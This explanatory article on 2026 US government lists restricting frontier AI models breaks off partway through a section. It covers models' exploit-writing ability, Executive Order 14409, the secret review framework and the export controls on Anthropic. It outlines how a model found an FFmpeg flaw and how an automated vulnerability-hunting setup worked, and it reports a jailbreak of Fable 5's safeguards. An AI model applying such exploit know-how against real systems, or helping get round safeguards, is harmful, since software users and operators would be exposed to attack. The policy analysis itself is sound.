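# Government lists of companies approved to use the most capable AI models, and whether they improve security

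## Why governments began to restrict who may use the strongest AI models

An approved list, which the press usually calls a whitelist, names the organisations that a government allows to use an artificial intelligence (AI) model withheld from others. The United States began to use such lists in June 2026, after developers had produced models that could find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. The lists are meant to give software makers, banks, hospitals and public agencies time to repair their systems before criminals and hostile states get equally powerful tools. Security researchers disagree about whether they achieve this.

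The restricted models are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their makers do not build them mainly for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that their employer, the American company Anthropic, had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. This ability came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working unsupervised. So a government that restricts such a model because of its hacking ability also restricts a product that people want for ordinary programming and office work.

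### How a model finds, exploits and fixes a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's developers don't know about it, and an N-day once they know about it but many users haven't installed the patch.

Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that nearly every major video service relies on. When FFmpeg decodes one common format, it divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. An empty entry in the table holds the number 65,535, which stands for "no slice yet". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice ever gets that number, but the code didn't stop the count from going that high. An attacker could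 build a frame with 65,536 slices. Because the count starts at zero, the last slice would be number 65,535, and the decoder would mistake a block that doesn't exist for a real neighbour, write data outside the proper area of memory, and crash. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

To patch the flaw, someone has to notice that a real slice can reach the reserved number, and then make that impossible. An attacker needs the same insight but also has to turn the flaw into a useful exploit, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard in this case.

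The researchers used a simple method to find flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws, and ran the program to check each one. It then either reported that there was no bug or provided a demonstration attack with steps to reproduce it. Many copies of the model ran in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over a network.

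Earlier models could already find a fair number of software flaws. The bigger change in spring 2026 was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When researchers reran the experiment with the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, named this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Carlini and colleagues mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. That is an anecdote, but it may matter more for policy than the Firefox results, because a shortage of skilled attackers had been protecting a lot of flawed software.

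These figures come from the company that sells the model, but outside testers also found that it improved on earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the improvement was clearest in simulated attacks with many stages. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws has less support. When the company published it, expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from those results.

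Lawyers and officials call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications, and the term now also covers tools that can be used for both defence and attack. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared the strongest models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. Defensive and offensive uses are unusually hard to tell apart when a request concerns software flaws. A bank's security team and a criminal trying to break into the bank's systems may type the same request, so a developer who wants to serve only the bank has to know something about the person asking.

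### The Mythos announcement and the turn in Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped eventually to offer models this capable widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

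A limited release is meant to give defenders lead time, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues are less sure about the short run, when attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly. How much lead time defenders need depends on how fast they can patch, and in April the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found.

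A company that withholds a model delays access to its capabilities only until a competitor offers the same ones. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. According to Axios, the Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling the previous government's AI safety efforts but was now considering a formal role in vetting new models. Its relationship with Anthropic was strained, as the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier. Leading laboratories cooperated with the White House, partly because they hoped to avoid harsher measures.

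### Four ways to release such a model

A developer can release the model to everyone and rely on safeguards. The usual safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic now does this with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. A classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also hinder honest security work, and a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, may defeat it.

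A developer can also check users itself and give a less restricted version of its model to those who pass, so a private company chooses who gets a powerful defensive tool. Project Glasswing worked this way at first. Since 6 October 2026, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three access tiers, which differ in what the model will do for the user. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak.

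With an approved list, officials decide who may use a model, or share that decision with the developer. They may know things the developer does not, such as which firms a foreign intelligence service has penetrated, or which small utility's failure would disrupt a whole region. The US government calls a chosen organisation a "trusted partner". The status has commercial value, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, although outsiders could not tell how to get it.

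A criteria-based licence would instead be open to any applicant that meets published conditions, much as anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence. The government would still decide, but a refused applicant could see which condition it had failed. The United States does not appear to have such a licence for users of these models. Anthropic's tiers are the closest in form because teams apply for them, but the company judges the applications.

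In practice, developers combine these arrangements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and then to the public, but limited the model's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

### What happened between April and December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to chosen organisations.
- 5 May: The Commerce Department announces agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
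- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit their strongest models to a voluntary government review.
- June: The government issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspends access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.
- June and July: Officials approve a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restores their access.
- 17 July: CNBC reports, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials now choose which companies get the newest models; a White House official denies that it approves releases.
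- 3 August: The White House finalises the voluntary framework that the June order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gives no details.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses so that they can fix vulnerabilities, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports.
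- 8 September: Amazon makes Astra generally available to its cloud customers, as announced in AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).
- 29 September: President Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, described by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
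- 3 December: The six companies agree to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The December milestones cover how companies control their own models, not who may use a restricted one. Rules on access should be in the August framework, which the White House had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

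### Four questions the evidence can address

Whether approved lists improve security is too broad a question to test. It contains at least four narrower questions, and a list could do well on one and badly on another. Delaying attackers by a few weeks might help a great deal, but only if defenders patch quickly.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. These discoveries improve security only when someone writes patches and users install them. The list itself improves security only if this happens sooner than it would have under a wider release.

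A list of approved companies can slow only those adversaries who would otherwise have got the model from its developer. They can still use a rival model of equal strength, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without permission. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the August framework would not cover open-weight models.

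How much domestic developers lose from a list depends heavily on how long it lasts and whether customers wait or go elsewhere. The suspension of Mythos 5 cut off paying customers, including any who used the model for work unrelated to security. In a milder case, Astra went on general sale on Amazon's cloud five days after its limited release.

Mistakes in deciding who gets access may be hard to find and correct. Officials may approve a company that leaks its access, or refuse a hospital network that badly needs it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where its thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. The threshold is classified under the June order, whose full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the standard clause that it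 creates no right enforceable in court. A refused company would have to challenge the decision without knowing what standard was used or which of its competitors had met it.

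## What Executive Order 14409 sets up

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It generally can't impose duties on private companies unless a statute authorizes it. Most of Executive Order 14409 deals with the government's own affairs, such as hardening federal networks, hiring cybersecurity specialists and setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 3, which is a few hundred words long, is the part that matters for approved lists.

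Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a test for deciding which models need special handling and a voluntary procedure for handling them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps civilian agencies and private companies defend theirs.

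### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model. Under section 3(a), agencies must "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a covered frontier model. The order does not otherwise define the term, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

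Keeping the tasks secret is sensible because detailed offensive benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer can't insist on seeing its model's score. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) took the word "maintain" to mean that the benchmark would change as models improve. It contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. If this reading is right, a model covered today might fall below a later threshold, but the order doesn't require officials to lift restrictions when that happens.

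The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials. The order is slightly unclear about which decision this is. Read strictly, the sentence refers to the threshold, but Cooley's attorneys understood it to cover the designation of particular models. If it covers both, the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

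Section 3 also gives the White House chief of staff a role. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worried that her role suggested political judgement would outrank technical expertise. The order only has the lead agencies consult her, through the National Cyber Director, which is weak support for that concern but doesn't rule it out.

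The remaining steps depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If so, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to the model.

News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but the 30 days are counted back from release to the first chosen companies, not to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a first group of banks and software companies on 1 October. The government could have it from about 1 September, and everyone else would still be waiting after 1 October. The 30-day limit covers only September. The order doesn't limit how long the government and the chosen companies can then have the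 model to themselves, which is the period when an approved list operates.

The window also runs up to a date the developer plans, and the order doesn't require the developer to postpone that date if the reviewers haven't finished.

While the government holds the model, it must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details of those rules to the framework. They matter because a stolen copy of the model would defeat the purpose of restricting it. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, and that participating companies might face probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

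The rules on use also matter because the NSA, which reviews these models, is likely to use them too. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

The CSIS researchers pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, like the companies in the May announcement, had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. They saw the order largely as an extension of that practice to more agencies, and doubted it would change how developers dealt with the government. This seems right about testing, but it leaves out the choice of partners. The Commerce agreements were about what a model can do, while under section 3(b) officials also help decide which of a developer's customers get it first.

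### The clauses on licensing and legal rights

Under Section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore skip the review, or release a model to customers it chooses, without breaking the order.

Even without the disclaimer, the order probably could not lawfully have created a permit system. An analysis on Just Security, a legal and policy site, argues that the administration would have needed to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress. The author expected courts to block any attempt quickly.

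But the clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves any authority they already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to apply export controls to two Anthropic models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. This is a reasonable description of the policy, since the controls cut off access to models already in use, but it goes too far as a reading of the text, which rules out only section 3 as a legal basis for restricting models.

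Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", that anyone could enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A company left off the list therefore can't sue officials for failing to follow the order, though it could still try to rely on another law.

The clause also affects developers. If the government kept a model for 60 days, or an official leaked it, the developer could not use the order to enforce the 30-day limit or the confidentiality rules. It would need a separate contract or a statute that protects trade secrets. The order gives developers no appeal or remedy. According to Campus Technology, five Democratic senators asked the administration in a letter of 3 August what appeal or remedy developers would have.

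### How the signed order differs from the May draft

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, had phoned the president to object. He was reportedly concerned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

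The draft had leaked by then, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. It is very close to the order Trump signed twelve days later. Both include the classified benchmark, the NSA director's decision and the joint choice of partners, and the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing is identical.

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also has agencies consult the standards institute NIST through the Secretary of Commerce rather than directly through NIST's director.

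Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Comparing the two texts supports that judgement. Sacks objected that a voluntary system might become compulsory, and shortening the window doesn't address that. Frazier and Rozenshtein had pointed out that, under the draft, a company that took part in the review would release its product later than one that didn't. The shorter window does reduce that delay.

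The shorter window may also make the review worse. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had enough staff to review every model even in 90 days. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who counted six models released within three months. With 30 days, reviewers have a third of the time for each model. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the scheme includes a review too short to identify the risks, developers who decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

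None of the changes affected how partners are selected. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that a government role in choosing partners, combined with a secret benchmark, would let officials pick winners and losers, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks. They still favoured the order because, they argued, the government would otherwise get access to models through back channels, on terms settled case by case. Their support therefore depends on the order producing stable rules, but the order contains hardly any rules for selecting partners.

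### What the order leaves undecided

Under the order, the purpose of early access is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", but the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. A large bank, a maker of widely used software and a regional electricity company could each claim to serve that purpose, and officials would have no basis in the order for ranking them. It also doesn't specify what happens when the developer and the government disagree about a candidate, whether a partner can lose its status, or whether foreign companies and governments are eligible.

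Section 2 hints at who should benefit. It instructs CISA to issue directives and guidance that help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations have small security teams, and few are likely to be important customers of an AI company. But section 3 doesn't refer to this passage, so the order doesn't require anyone to include such organisations on a list of trusted partners.

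In October the government said the chosen partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). If this is how selection usually works, an organisation has to be a developer's customer, or at least known to one, before officials consider it. That would favour large companies over the hospitals and utilities in section 2.

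The order also sets no end date for restricted access, and no test that a model or its safeguards must pass before a developer that agreed to a limited release can open the model to the public. A developer that never agreed to a limited release can do so at any time.

The order also does not specify what happens if reviewers find something alarming. The agencies might ask the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or limit the model to a small group, and the developer might refuse. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal story of 20 May, that people familiar with the draft expected it to put off the question of what to do when vetting found a problem. Because the order is supposed to be voluntary, it could hardly have included a penalty, but it could have set out what officials would recommend and how quickly. In a dispute, the government's options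 are persuasion, its power as a large customer, and laws outside the order.

### The framework that officials finished in August

The voluntary framework was supposed to fill many of these gaps. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that it had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished text with staff from these and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

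What outsiders know of its contents comes almost entirely from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, which reports these provisions:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. There is no clear definition of "state of the art" or of "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are out.
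- During the 30-day review, employees have limited access to the model. It has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office runs it.

The reported definition differs somewhat from Section 3 of the order, which bases coverage on a cyber benchmark and doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. "National security risk" could include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or it could be a loose description of the same benchmark. Campus Technology describes the framework as covering proprietary models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which is closer to the order. "State of the art" is a relative term, so a model might drop out of the framework once better ones appear. Restrictions on access to it would then end, but no report describes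 such a rule.

The limit on employees presumably applies to the developer's own staff, though Axios does not say so. It makes sense for security because an insider could steal or misuse the model before anyone has assessed it. It could also slow the developer's own work, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and run research long before customers see them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. Reviewers would then test roughly what customers will get, but the developer's staff might have been using the model for some time before the limits and logs began.

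The White House made one concession to the companies. It accepted a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, according to Campus Technology, citing Politico. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. If those users are members of the public, some could use a version of a model before its review. How much this matters depends on the wording, which nobody has published.

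The exemption for open models is the best supported of the reported details. Dahlkamp and colleagues heard about it from three people familiar with the policy, separately from Axios' report. They noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, which may be why officials thought they could wait. The exemption is still odd, because a review before release would be worth more for an open model. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Officials may have had doubts too, since Mitchell (2026) reported on 5 August, in a second *SCOOP*, that they had told companies at the meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

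Accounts differ on whether the companies formally accepted the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology found that the White House had announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described one. These accounts could both be true if the companies agreed informally. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was also uncertain whether foreign governments could qualify as partners, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with them as an open question in mid-October.

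The framework's text remains secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first release of 132 pages was almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to hand over the framework at all (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

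The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny summarised on 6 November. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets. But in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that officials don't "broadcast" things just because they are unclassified, which seems to imply that the framework was unclassified.

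The index also lists a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The draft includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified it as the record covering the legal basis for the framework, and withheld it too.

The reported provisions all date from early August. Officials could have rewritten the document since then without anyone outside the process knowing, for instance by extending it to cover open-weight models.

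## How companies were approved in June and July 2026

The next powerful models were ready well before the August framework. Anthropic released two on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI planned to release its own at the end of the month. Officials had no framework to apply, so they sent Anthropic an export-control letter that carried legal penalties and asked OpenAI to hold back. For a time, each company could offer its strongest model only to organisations the government had accepted.

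### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go on sale and come off again

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 had heavier safeguards and was for the general public, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Accounts differ on what the government thought of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both could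 be true if officials objected after the launch, as David Sacks's account suggests. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic then refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence for any of these transactions, which Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, lists:

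- sending or taking either model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- passing it on within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

The company would have to apply for individual licences until Commerce sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

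American citizens were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This was harder with business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that many use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Suppose an American bank had built Fable 5 into the tool that checks its code. Anthropic would receive requests from the bank's software without knowing whether the programmer behind each one was American or Canadian, and a Canadian might count as a foreign person even when working in New York. The notice was roughly 90 minutes, according to Quartz. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access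 to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Officials gave more than one reason for the directive. Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This second reason is an argument for giving defenders lead time, but the directive also took the newest model away from the Glasswing defenders.

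### How a letter to one company can control exports

Export law covers information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague while both are in California, she has exported them to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under these rules, so the directive probably applied to fewer people than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests.

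Exporters can normally check a published list to see whether their product is controlled. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published draft or public comment, and other companies can keep selling similar products. According to Just Security, Commerce had already used such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop American firms selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

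One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in one of a set of named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Officials review applications under that section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had a better chance of getting its customers back by persuading Commerce to change the letter than by applying for licences. Lutnick also applied the requirement to every country, including Canada, which the law firm Mayer Brown called unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

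The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The statute applies it to technology that several agencies have first identified together, in a process that includes public comment.

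Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the action against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. So Commerce could take a product off the world market on a Friday evening without their approval. Kessler said that Commerce had relied on its own risk evaluation, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments.

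The letter's effect also depended on what exactly it controlled. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. These fit the legal definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign employees.
- Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code. A control on these could justify shutting out foreign users only if Anthropic's filters failed to block them.
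- Any use of the running model. This is the broadest reading, and the only one under which the nationality of every user matters.

Lutnick's letter took the third approach. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, and whether the department could change that position by letter remains disputed. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Approved lists depend on the third approach. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the government no customers to approve.

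### The annex to the letter of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. Co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5. More than 100 US institutions qualified, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Under the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in Annex A, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees.

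Annex A was legally a list of exemptions from an export rule, but it also solved Anthropic's problem of checking users' nationality, because the company could ask where they worked instead. A Canadian or Chinese employee of a listed organisation had the same permission as an American one. Officials had vetted the employers, but any further checks on individual staff would presumably fall to those employers or to Anthropic.

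The directive covered only foreign persons, so a US company whose staff were all American citizens seems not to have needed an exemption. But if it wasn't on the list, it still didn't get Mythos 5, because Anthropic restored access only to the approved group. Anthropic did this mainly because it could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

Annex A has not become public, unlike the first letter, dated 12 June, which Bloomberg published four days after Anthropic received it. Journalists at Semafor, Axios and Bloomberg saw the second letter and quoted from it, but did not name any organisation in the annex. Fatimah (2026) reported the next day, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Semafor mentioned major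 companies and government agencies.

About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz. Anthropic spoke of *restoring* access, which suggests that the approved organisations came mostly from that group. If so, officials readmitted somewhat more than half of it. The rest included the foreign partners, though how many of the 200 were foreign is unknown. Semafor reported that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. This concern may have influenced the choice, and a government may be better placed than a software company to judge that kind of risk. But because officials published no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they left out the other firms on similar grounds or hadn't considered them yet.

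Approved companies could also lose their place on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

The letter left Fable 5 blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the worry was about who used the models. Everyone with Mythos 5 now belonged to an organisation that officials had accepted, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Its safeguards were the main protection against unknown customers using it for hacking, and the Amazon researchers had got round them.

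Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the reported technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to such commitments. None of these measures involved hardening the government's own systems, the condition the official had mentioned to Axios on 12 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

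The list of companies approved to use Mythos 5 seems to have stayed in use after the legal controls behind it ended. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls on both models were gone, but said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. Some legal requirement may have remained, since in mid-July S&P Global described the reversal as partial. If Anthropic's account is complete, though, the company was consulting officials about customers it could already legally serve.

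### GPT-5.6 and approval "customer by customer"

OpenAI never received such a letter, but the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, starting before the trouble with Anthropic. A person familiar with the talks said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

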